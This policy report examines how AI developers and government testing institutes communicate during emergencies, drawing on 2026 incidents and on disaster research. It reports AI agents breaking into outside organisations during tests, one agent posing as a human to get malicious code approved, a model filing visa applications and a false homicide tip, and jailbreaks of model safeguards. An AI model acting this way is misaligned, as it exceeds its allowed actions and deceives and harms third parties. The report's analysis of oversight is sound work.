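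In the Medicare incident, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 days to report it, and Services Australia took five and a half days to take the site offline. For 34 days after OpenAI had documented the flaw, a hostile hacker who found it could have used it. Services Australia did not know about that risk during the weeks OpenAI spent gathering facts.

A better address would have shortened only the Australian part of the delay. Shortening OpenAI's part required someone at the company who was willing and allowed to speak. OpenAI's August plan lists notifying affected parties among the decisions that need a clear owner, but does not mention telling a government. In October, Kwon went further and promised to use "all the right channels" so that several parts of a government would hear. The published accounts of his evidence do not name those channels.

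### Anthropic, Google and UK AISI

Other developers besides OpenAI also learned late. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A case involving Google's Gemini took place in May, and Google confirmed it in September. Conger and colleagues wrote that in every such case at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, the company found out afterwards. The months between these events and their disclosure are a poor guide to how quickly anyone warned the victims or a government, since a company may warn both long before it tells the public.

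One company's announcement can prompt others to check their own records. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar behaviour, and its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney hearing that the company had found no breach of an Australian government website. If a government had learned about OpenAI's agents in private, it could have asked the other developers to check their records immediately. An institute that has agreements with all the leading companies is well placed to make that request, and can do so without naming the company that prompted it.

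In July, agents in one of UK AISI's tests acted on the live internet. The institute had some of the same reasons as a company to hesitate before reporting the incident, because it would want to establish the facts first and it depends on developers who trust it with unreleased models. It would also have to consider the model's developer and the owners of any systems the agents had interacted with. The published British memoranda don't oblige the institute to report such an accident to a company. A crisis channel would need to carry reports from governments to companies as well as from companies to governments.

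### When the testing stops

Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement and a week before its own announcement. It described the suspension on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If "external" included the hacking tests that government institutes run, the suspension removed one of the main reasons for evaluators and Anthropic's staff to talk while Anthropic had an incident to explain.

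The institutes and Anthropic may have kept talking during the pause. They also work together on biological risks and safeguards, and staff who know each other can talk even when there is no test to discuss. Henry de Zoete claimed in September that UK AISI was in daily conversation with Anthropic, which suggests that the relationship had lasted through the most difficult weeks, or had at least recovered.

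Stopping hacking tests after an accident is a sensible precaution. OpenAI did much the same in July, when it shut down the evaluation that had led to the break-in and kept even lower-risk cyber tests under review. But if a company and a government speak only when there is a model to test, an incident that pauses testing may also end their contact just when it becomes urgent. Naming a person on the job to stay in touch while testing is paused would avoid this and cost very little.

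### How much weight the cases can bear

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. Services Australia judged the Medicare breach low-impact, and OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe event of its kind that it had found. Staff who believed lives were at risk would surely have moved faster than staff who thought they had found a flaw in a statistics website. But the victims cooperated and no hostile government was involved, so in some ways these were easy cases.

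There are few known incidents, and most of the detail comes from one company. Conger and colleagues found that OpenAI had disclosed more rogue incidents than any other AI developer, which may mean that it had more accidents, searched more thoroughly, or was more candid. The Australian emails and texts are public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. No comparable set of messages is public from Washington or London, where the testing relationships are older and closer.

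An engineer at OpenAI may have called an evaluator at CAISI or UK AISI on 20 July, and neither would have had much reason to publicise the call. CAISI's absence from the public accounts is therefore only weak evidence that nobody told it. The evidence about Australia is much firmer, because the messages show that the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days late.

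## How the relationships held under political pressure

Routine model testing continued despite political trouble in 2026. Anthropic kept working with American government testers while it was suing the Pentagon, and CAISI signed up three more developers within weeks of losing a director. The channels for urgent messages held up less well. In June, when the US government wanted Anthropic to act at once, the order came from another part of the Commerce Department, with no explanation that the company could check. By December, a company with an emergency could contact at least six offices in Washington, and no public document specified which to call first.

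### An institute without a permanent director

Collin Burns was director for four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after only a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November.

The leadership change matters less if the evaluators stay, because a company's engineers talk mostly to them. The Associated Press mentioned other departures but gave no number. Even if the evaluators stay, someone senior has to decide in an emergency whether to alert another agency, and an acting director who also runs NIST has many other duties.

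The institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Staffing one desk day and night takes about five full-time people, since a week has 168 hours. The institute could probably afford that, but it would have to give up some testing.

The institute has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress started asking why. Testing may have continued, and some companies may prefer evaluators that don't publish their results. But outsiders can no longer easily judge how well the institute knows the newest models, and that knowledge is the main reason to call it rather than someone else.

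Control of the institute has been moving towards the White House. Around April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. On 12 October, CNA carried a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Four weeks later, Associated Press described an informal reporting line to a White House office, which may be part of the same plan. The three officials have not been named, so company engineers may not know whether their usual contact is one of them.

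### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began in February 2026, was a harder test because it put a company with a testing agreement in open conflict with part of the government. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worried that the military could use the company's models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and he refused to concede. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security.

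In March the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The designation allowed the government to stop contractors from using the company's products. Trump also told the whole federal government to stop working with Anthropic, according to CNN's *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*.

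Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with different results. In August a federal judge in California found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the first designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of defence work, but the ruling does not bar them from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's ruling.

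Testing continued throughout the spring. In May, two months after the designations, a government spokesperson said Anthropic's testing partnership was ongoing under a renegotiated agreement. In the weeks before releasing Claude Fable 5 in early June, Anthropic also worked with the US government to test the model's safeguards by attacking them. It probably helped that CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its evaluators had no part in the Pentagon's dispute.

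This is good evidence that a testing relationship can survive a fight with another part of the government, but weaker evidence about emergencies. Both sides wanted the tests, whereas a company that reports an accident may be giving material to its opponent in court.

The appeals court majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into its Claude models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges also cited occasions when a model had supposedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. Nothing suggests that any of this came from CAISI's tests. But a company's lawyers could conclude that candidly explaining a safeguard, or admitting a fault the company has since fixed, might later help the government's case.

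Rahman, in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, quotes a Securities and Exchange Commission filing in which Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to investigations, licensing restrictions and visa action against its staff. Companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic expects any of these actions. Still, the government approved skilled-worker visas for 219 people at Anthropic between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. An engineer who needs a visa to stay in the country has a personal reason to leave contact with the government to someone else.

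### The order of 12 June

The clearest case of a government urgently contacting an AI company is the Commerce Department's order that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced that evening that it was removing access for everyone.

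A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally handles export controls, though Anthropic, Bloomberg and CNN do not name an office. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the action the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

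Anthropic acted quickly partly because the order had legal force, but the order also arrived during working hours, at 2.21 p.m. at the company's San Francisco headquarters. The episode therefore doesn't show whether the government could have reached anyone there at three in the morning.

The order was much less effective at getting Anthropic to understand and believe it. The letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, but the company had received only verbal evidence of this. It reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and called the order a misunderstanding.

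This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models back in service. The government may have known something it couldn't put in a letter. But even if the danger was real, Anthropic's engineers couldn't fix a weakness that nobody had properly described to them.

Some people in government could have described the jailbreak. In the weeks before the release, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. If CAISI had called Anthropic first, CAISI's evaluators might have explained the jailbreak to the company, or told their own department that it was minor. Officials may have consulted CAISI privately, but neither Anthropic's statement nor news reports of the order mention this.

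A conversation might also have made the order more precise. It was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic shut out Americans too, because it did not try to separate its customers by nationality. The order as Anthropic described it also barred any foreign engineers who might have been needed to fix the model, and presumably the British evaluators who had just helped to test it. In a real emergency, those people would have been among the most useful. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the commercial model, so a mistaken order could do a lot of harm.

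Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. But on 12 June, it had no one who could answer questions about the order while it decided how to comply.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British evaluators

In a less formal instruction in September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior official explained the request to Politico (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

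The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and the official said, "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its public release and its work on Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch. Both cases fit the policy only if American evaluators went first, and the published dates don't show whether they did.

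Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. It announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and promised to work with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the White House's request so far. This is plausible, but Anthropic declined to comment, and it may have decided on its own to be careful about foreign access after the June order.

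The British account was less alarming than the news reports. In his September letter to Parliament, Henry de Zoete acknowledged that UK AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 but said the institute was in daily contact with industry. By October the institute was testing the newest models and the US administration had reportedly dropped its request, so the restriction seems to have lasted only weeks.

During those weeks, UK AISI would have been less useful in an emergency involving Mythos 5.1. If the model had got into a British hospital's network, the institute could have called Anthropic, but its evaluators would have had to judge the danger from what they knew of earlier models. They still knew a fair amount, since they had tested Mythos Preview and worked on Fable 5.

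Nothing suggests that the White House asked companies to withhold warnings as well as models. But a company that had just agreed to give the US government access first might want its approval before warning the UK government, and getting that approval could take hours.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced another White House body, the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

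The Force took its first action within a week, after a report from Anthropic. Anthropic had discovered several incidents involving its models in late September. On Thursday 8 October it told the State Department that a model under test had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form on the department's website. The department had not processed any of them. Claude had also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that the Force responded by telling the whole industry that companies must disclose such incidents promptly and must notify those affected.

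Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) called this a mandate in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, but they also pointed out, in a passage that TVN24 relayed, that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The statement did warn that the government would not tolerate "delayed notification".

On 15 October the Force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends around 12 February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This is the closest thing to a crisis channel that the US government has publicly planned. If it works, it could fill the gap that the testing agreements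 appear to leave.

By early December there was no public sign that Michael's reporting system was in operation. On 3 December administration officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and they aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The dates CNA lists are all for controls inside the companies, not for the reporting system.

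### Whom to call in December 2026

A company with an urgent message for Washington could make a reasonable case for calling any of the offices in this table.

| Office | Its part in AI by December 2026 | Difficulty for an urgent message |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Tests models under the agreements | Acting director; no power to order action |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates dealings with AI companies; plans a reporting system | No sign that the system is running |
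| Office of the National Cyber Director | Asked companies to delay British testing; its head works with Clayton on the accord | No published role in receiving incident reports |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises on the classified tests of hacking ability | Mainly a policy office |
| CISA and the NSA | Wrote the October incident practices with CAISSI | May not know an unreleased model |
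| Justice Department's task force | Coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI; includes the FBI | Can prosecute the caller |

The Justice Department announced its task force on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It therefore gives officials a clear way to contact each other, but not one that companies can use.

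The National Security Council, which traditionally coordinates security policy for the President and runs the White House Situation Room, staffed day and night, is missing from the table. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out that the June executive order on testing AI models gives the council no stated role.

A large company probably has lobbyists and security staff who know most of these offices, and in a catastrophe it would call several at once. The risk is greater in the first hour of an ambiguous incident, when an engineer isn't yet sure it is serious and wants to make one quiet call. A year earlier, the obvious choice would have been her usual contact at CAISI. She might still call that person, unless the institute's uncertain ties to the White House put her off.

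### Is it better to be closer to the White House?

There is a practical case for moving the institute's senior staff. In June and September, the messages to companies came from offices outside CAISI. If the institute's leaders worked next to Cairncross, they could check the technical facts before such an instruction went out, and might prevent another unexplained letter like the one in June. A company's warning would also more quickly reach people with the authority to act on it. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which would help it.

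Critics fear that the White House will politicise the institute's work and officials will alter or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter, to be decided in secret by the executive. Political influence is more damaging than secrecy, which may suit a company that sends a warning. If evaluators found two days before a release that a model could help make a nerve agent, they would need to tell the company plainly, even if the White House was hoping for a successful launch.

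A company that has fallen out with the government worries instead about where its own report will end up. Michael, who is to build the reporting system, is a senior official at the Pentagon, which is fighting Anthropic in court. Ferguson's commission can sue companies that mislead consumers. Anthropic would be reporting its accidents to a body led partly by its opponents and regulators.

The Force issued its public warning within about a day of Anthropic's notice to the State Department. Some criticism was fair, since the first visa application dated from May and Anthropic had known about the incidents since late September. The warning may make other companies report faster. It may also persuade some to keep quiet about incidents that nobody else is likely to trace, since they avoid the rebuke if they aren't found out.

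The effect will probably depend on what the company is reporting. If its model weights have been stolen, it is a victim that needs help from the intelligence agencies, which Clayton oversees, so a route through the Force should be faster. But engineers reporting that their company's own agents broke into a hospital would be admitting to possible wrongdoing. They would probably speak more freely to an evaluator they know, especially if that evaluator could pass on the technical facts needed to protect the hospital without starting an investigation of the company. No published rule permits CAISSI's staff to do that.

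## Evidence from exercises and from other kinds of emergency

No published account describes a drill in which an AI company and a testing institute practised sending each other an urgent message. CISA has rehearsed AI incidents with companies at least twice, but it named neither testing institute among the participants. Most evidence on whether people communicate better in an emergency if they already know each other comes from disaster research and two large hacks. It suggests that knowing each other helps, though mainly among people who deal with emergencies for a living.

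### The 2024 exercises

On 13 June 2024, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's programme for working with private companies, gathered more than 50 AI experts at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, to talk through an invented emergency for four hours. CISA called the event the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that 15 companies participated, including OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM. The FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department also took part, and the British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies observed.

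At the time, CISA said only that participants had simulated an incident involving an "AI-enabled system" and had worked through how their organisations would share information. An executive from Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part, described the scenario as the compromise of a critical AI system.

Clayton Romans, an associate director at the JCDC, said the exercise had helped CISA and the companies work out whom to call on the other side when an AI incident happens, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). This was the most useful result for a crisis channel. Romans also told CyberScoop that newer AI companies and the JCDC's older partners needed a shared vocabulary. Both problems resurfaced in Australia two years later, when OpenAI called a break-in by its own agent a "security vulnerability" and reported it to a public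 inbox.

Australia's cyber security centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, was an observer in Reston, but OpenAI's email in 2026 went to a different agency. The observers may never have spoken to OpenAI's staff in 2024, and people in the industry change jobs often. But contacts made in one afternoon are easy to lose if nobody writes them down and checks them.

Participants in the exercise could not have rehearsed using a testing agreement, because US AISI did not sign its first two until August 2024. Someone from the institute may have attended, since CISA's list of participants was incomplete.

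The JCDC held a second exercise that September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The scenario was an AI security incident in financial services. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants, including operators of critical infrastructure that were building AI into their own systems, tested a draft of the agency's guide to handling such incidents. Including these operators made the exercise more realistic, because a company that uses a model, such as a bank, is often the first to see it go wrong. CISA has not published how well the draft worked or how long participants took to reach one another. A tabletop exercise is a poor test of how quickly people can reach each other, because they are already in the same room.

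### The playbook

CISA published the finished guide, the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, on 14 January 2025. It explains how a company can voluntarily report an AI-related cyber incident or weakness to CISA, and how CISA will check the information and pass it on. It also includes checklists of the details to report. The company can limit who sees its information by marking it with a colour. Red, the strictest, restricts it to the individuals who receive it.

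The playbook comes closer to a crisis channel than any published testing agreement does. A company that follows it knows whom to tell, what to say and how the recipient will handle the message. CISA also staffs a telephone line at its operations centre day and night.

However, the playbook's protection depends partly on a 2015 law that keeps cyber threat information out of public records when companies share it with the government. Congress let that law lapse on 1 October 2025 and did not revive it until mid-November. A company that discovered an intrusion during those six weeks would have had to decide whether to tell the government without the law's protection.

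The playbook's route also leads to CISA, whose staff may never have seen the model. CISA could ask the testing institute for help, but the playbook is voluntary and does not oblige it to. Both the playbook and the exercises dealt mainly with outsiders attacking AI systems. In the incidents of 2026, the AI agents were the intruders, and the company that knew the most about them was also the one most responsible for explaining what they had done.

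### Exercises since 2024

A copy of CISA's page from September 2025 still listed only the two exercises. Since then the agency's position has become less certain. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that CISA had no visible part in the Super Intelligence Force when President Trump announced it in October 2026. CISA did help write the voluntary practices for AI incidents released less than two weeks later, so the administration has not excluded the agency from this work. But the Force plans to build its own system for early warnings from AI companies, and it may have to find again the people CISA identified in 2024.

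The US Army has also held tabletop exercises with AI companies. The first, in September 2025, brought together about 15 chief executives. The second, at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, involved 14 senior security executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. In its scenario, an enemy used AI during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. The executives had to suggest existing AI tools that might help.

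In this scenario, the companies were suppliers to the government's defence. Nobody had to admit an accident, and the Army does not mention a testing institute in its account. The event brought security executives together with the officers who run the Army's cyber operations, which might help if a company needed to reach the Pentagon urgently. It probably made no difference for Anthropic, which is suing the Pentagon and was not among the companies the Army named.

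A French exercise was closer to an ordinary cyber crisis. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, participants dealt with attacks involving a fictional airport, its AI supplier and another company. *AI & CYBER* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes a scenario in which the danger again came from outside, with a state-sponsored attacker, poisoned training data and a hidden backdoor in a model.

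No comparable British exercise with an AI company has been made public. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October 2026 that UK AISI would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and a government department to "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. The plan would give the testing institute a role in emergencies from the start, which CISA's exercises did not. The announcement did not mention a drill.

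OpenAI says it also runs its own preparedness exercises, in which teams work through different scenarios, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. AI executives have been discussing situations that include a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test environment, which is the case a crisis channel most needs to handle. But the discussions NDTV describes are mostly about how the public and politicians would react, and the article does not mention any government taking part.

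### Ties formed before a disaster

Researchers have studied prior relationships most closely in disasters that forced many agencies to work together. *Interagency Communication Networks During Emergencies* (Naim Kapucu, 2006) examines the response to the attack on the World Trade Center, using official reports, news coverage and interviews with managers to work out which organisations had dealt with each other. Organisations that had communicated often before 11 September 2001 found it easier to do so afterwards. Kapucu gave much of the credit to "boundary spanners", people whose job is to link their own organisation with others.

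An evaluator who speaks to a developer's engineers every week is a boundary spanner in this sense. But Kapucu studied how well agencies worked together over days and weeks, not how many minutes an existing relationship saved on the first call. Managers who remember a response as successful may also remember their relationships as better than they were.

New York also lost its emergency operations centre, which was in a building that collapsed that afternoon. The city rebuilt the centre at a pier on the Hudson River, where it happened to have been preparing a bioterrorism drill for 12 September. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who did fieldwork in the city in the weeks after the attack, found that the organisation survived the loss of its building because the people in it still knew how to work with each other (*Elements of Resilience After the World Trade Center Disaster*, 2003). People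 who know each other can also find another way to talk when a telephone line fails or a contact leaves.

*The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (Donald Moynihan, 2009) compares several emergencies, including wildfires in California, the attack on the Pentagon and Hurricane Katrina. In each, responders used the Incident Command System, a temporary hierarchy that puts people from many organisations under one command. Moynihan found that despite this formal structure, organisations still disputed who was in charge, and commanders relied on trust to get cooperation they could not order.

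The Pentagon response shows how such trust can form. Chris Combs, an agent in the FBI's Washington office, was a former firefighter whose job included working with local fire departments. He reached the scene within minutes and already knew the commanders. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) lists strong professional relationships as one of three reasons the response went well, along with the command system and a regional approach to emergencies. Combs was also there because of his job, and a friendship between two people in unrelated roles would have been much less useful.

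Agencies that know each other well can still fail badly in an emergency. New York's police and fire departments had worked in the same streets for generations, but each considered itself independent of the other. At 10.08 on the morning of September 11, 2001, a police helicopter pilot warned that he did not think the North Tower would last much longer. It fell at 10.28. The fire chiefs, who had men inside, had no reliable way to hear what the helicopters were reporting, and the two departments had no agreed route for passing on such a warning.

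A later study by Moynihan (2012), *Extra-Network Organizational Reputation and Blame Avoidance in Networks*, limits the case for prior ties the most. He returned to Hurricane Katrina and asked how organisations behave when they expect outsiders to judge them. Cooperation in a network depends on each member caring about its standing with the others. But in a visible disaster, an agency may care more about voters, the press or Congress, and try to avoid blame. In 2005, federal and state officials argued over who was responsible while people were still waiting for help.

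An AI company whose agents had entered a hospital's network would face the same kind of pressure. It would want to keep its evaluators' goodwill, but it would also have to consider investors, customers, courts and prosecutors. Moynihan's finding suggests that a good testing relationship would be weakest in this sort of case, unless the company had decided in advance what its staff could say.

### Colonial Pipeline

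Early on Friday 7 May 2021, a Colonial Pipeline employee found a ransom note on a company computer. Criminals had encrypted part of the company's business network. By shortly after 6 a.m., Colonial had stopped its whole pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company contacted the FBI within hours, according to Senate testimony in June 2021 by its chief executive, Joseph Blount.

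Colonial did not call CISA. The agency's acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators on 11 May that he had heard of the attack through the FBI. The FBI had passed on the news quickly, but Wales said that four days later CISA was still waiting for technical details from the company. CISA wanted those details so that it could warn other operators about how the attackers had got in.

This message followed an official route under a 2016 presidential directive, which told whichever federal agency first learned of a significant cyber incident to notify the others rapidly. A company therefore did not have to choose the right office. It is unclear whether anyone at Colonial knew the FBI agents personally, but they didn't need to, since most companies know that the FBI investigates crimes. An AI company in December 2026 has at least six offices to choose from, and choosing the wrong one would matter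 less if each had to pass urgent messages on. The second agency would still have to get the details it needs from a company that chose to call somebody else, which can take a long time, as it did for CISA.

Colonial had also postponed a voluntary security review by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency responsible for pipeline security. The review would have been the closest equivalent in this case to a testing relationship. It might have given the company a familiar person to call, but it might also have made no difference, because the company obviously needed criminal investigators that morning.

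Within three weeks, the TSA ordered the owners of important pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, a limit it later extended to 24, and to name a cybersecurity coordinator whom the government could reach at any hour. The published testing agreements have no equivalent of either rule. The TSA could impose both because it had legal power over the pipeline companies, which the testing institutes do not have over AI companies.

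### FireEye and SolarWinds

In late 2020 FireEye, an American company that investigates cyberattacks for clients, discovered that hackers had broken into its own network. On 8 December its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, announced that the hackers had stolen tools the company used to test its clients' defences. He said FireEye was already working with the FBI and Microsoft.

FireEye's investigators traced the intrusion to a tampered update of Orion, a SolarWinds program that thousands of organisations used to manage their networks. Mandia called SolarWinds' chief executive on Saturday 12 December. FireEye published its findings on Sunday, and that night, less than two days after the call, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion immediately.

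FireEye appears to have had no legal duty to tell the government anything. It had worked alongside the FBI on other companies' breaches for years, and Mandia had begun his career in computer security in the Air Force, so personal ties probably helped. But officials would have believed FireEye even if a stranger had called, because finding hackers was its business. UK AISI and CAISI have some of the same credibility when they report on a model. A hospital that reports strange behaviour on its network has much less, and would benefit from an institute that could vouch for it.

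An earlier attempt to investigate the same hack had failed. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed in late May 2020, more than six months before FireEye's announcement, odd traffic from a server running Orion. It brought in Mandiant, then part of FireEye, and investigators contacted SolarWinds. The engineers there could not find a flaw, and the enquiry faded out that summer. The right companies had been in touch, but none of them realised that the traffic was part of a much larger operation.

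Confidentiality terms that made sense in ordinary business also slowed the response in December. Microsoft found signs of the hackers at several government agencies, but its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in February 2021 that its contracts prevented it from telling one agency about another. Microsoft had to inform each victim separately and ask its officials to contact their colleagues elsewhere. A testing agreement that lets CAISI share a company's information only with named evaluators could similarly delay getting that information to CISA when CISA needs it.

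The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the response in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). Agencies told it that a central forum for government and companies had improved coordination, but that sharing information with each other was often slow and difficult. A company's familiarity with one office could not make up for poor information sharing between agencies.

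### Evaluators and emergency staff

The firefighters at the Pentagon and the investigators at FireEye already did emergency work, whereas evaluators mostly do research, which takes skill but usually isn't urgent. The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four people at UK AISI spending a Tuesday trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They sent it thousands of automated questions until it did.

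Some of the institute's roughly 100 employees came from British intelligence agencies, and may have worked in places with a duty officer and a night shift. The staff have also dealt with a live incident. During the cybersecurity tests that went wrong in July 2026, an agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get somebody to approve malicious code it had written on a live website. Narayan, who was defending the institute, told The Indian Express that UK AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". Its staff were already running the test, so the incident doesn't show how they would handle a call from outside. Still, it is better evidence of their ability to react than completed evaluations are.

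Evaluators would not need to run an emergency response. Combs helped at the Pentagon by connecting two organisations that needed each other, not by putting out the fire, and the FBI had given him the time and authority to make that connection. A testing institute could give one of its evaluators the same job, but its relationship with the company would then depend on that assignment as well as on the testing.

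### When the caller caused the harm

Colonial and FireEye were victims asking for help, which made them easier to sympathise with than a company whose AI agents have broken into somebody else's systems. Even so, a federal regulator later proposed fining Colonial almost $1 million for problems in how it ran its control room, including its preparation for a manual restart.

SolarWinds is a closer comparison, because it unknowingly spread the attack to its customers through its own product. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its head of security, Tim Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about its defences. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in 2025. By then Brown had been a defendant for two years. A security engineer at an AI company who knows of the case may want to consult a lawyer before first calling the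 government.

OpenAI came under similar pressure soon after it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. On 3 August 2026, 15 Republican state attorneys general asked it to preserve any relevant documents and wrote that it might have violated consumer protection laws, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI said it had asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's AI safety specialists at the centre of the new cybersecurity tests. Despite the pressure, OpenAI apparently still wanted to work with the evaluators it knew. But its request was about planned tests, and it may be less willing to tell those evaluators about its next accident.

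SolarWinds learned about the tampered software from a customer, who knew whom to call because SolarWinds's name was on the product. A hospital that finds an unfamiliar AI agent on its servers may not know who built it. Hugging Face needed time to find the name of an OpenAI server in the evidence. Evaluators who have watched several companies' models attack a simulated network might recognise a habit or a tool and suggest which developer to call first. Disaster responders rarely have to identify whose emergency it is, so the research on prior ties offers little guidance here, and no published exercise has tested this kind of identification.

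## Proposals to add an emergency function, and the objections

Researchers had proposed most parts of a crisis channel by 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their designs included a central office for reports, a hotline with trained staff, contact lists and regular drills. Several 2026 bills would give the American institute a permanent legal basis or require companies to report incidents, but none of the published summaries mentions a phone line staffed at night. The companies and the institutes could create one by adding a page to their testing agreements, without a new law.

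### Who would report, and to whom

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) propose a reporting system adapted from the way security researchers report software flaws. A "finder", such as a developer or an outside tester, discovers that a model can do something dangerous and tells a "coordinator", a government office that collects these reports. The coordinator passes the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger. The finder only needs to know how to contact the coordinator, but a company that already knows the right official elsewhere can still call that person directly.

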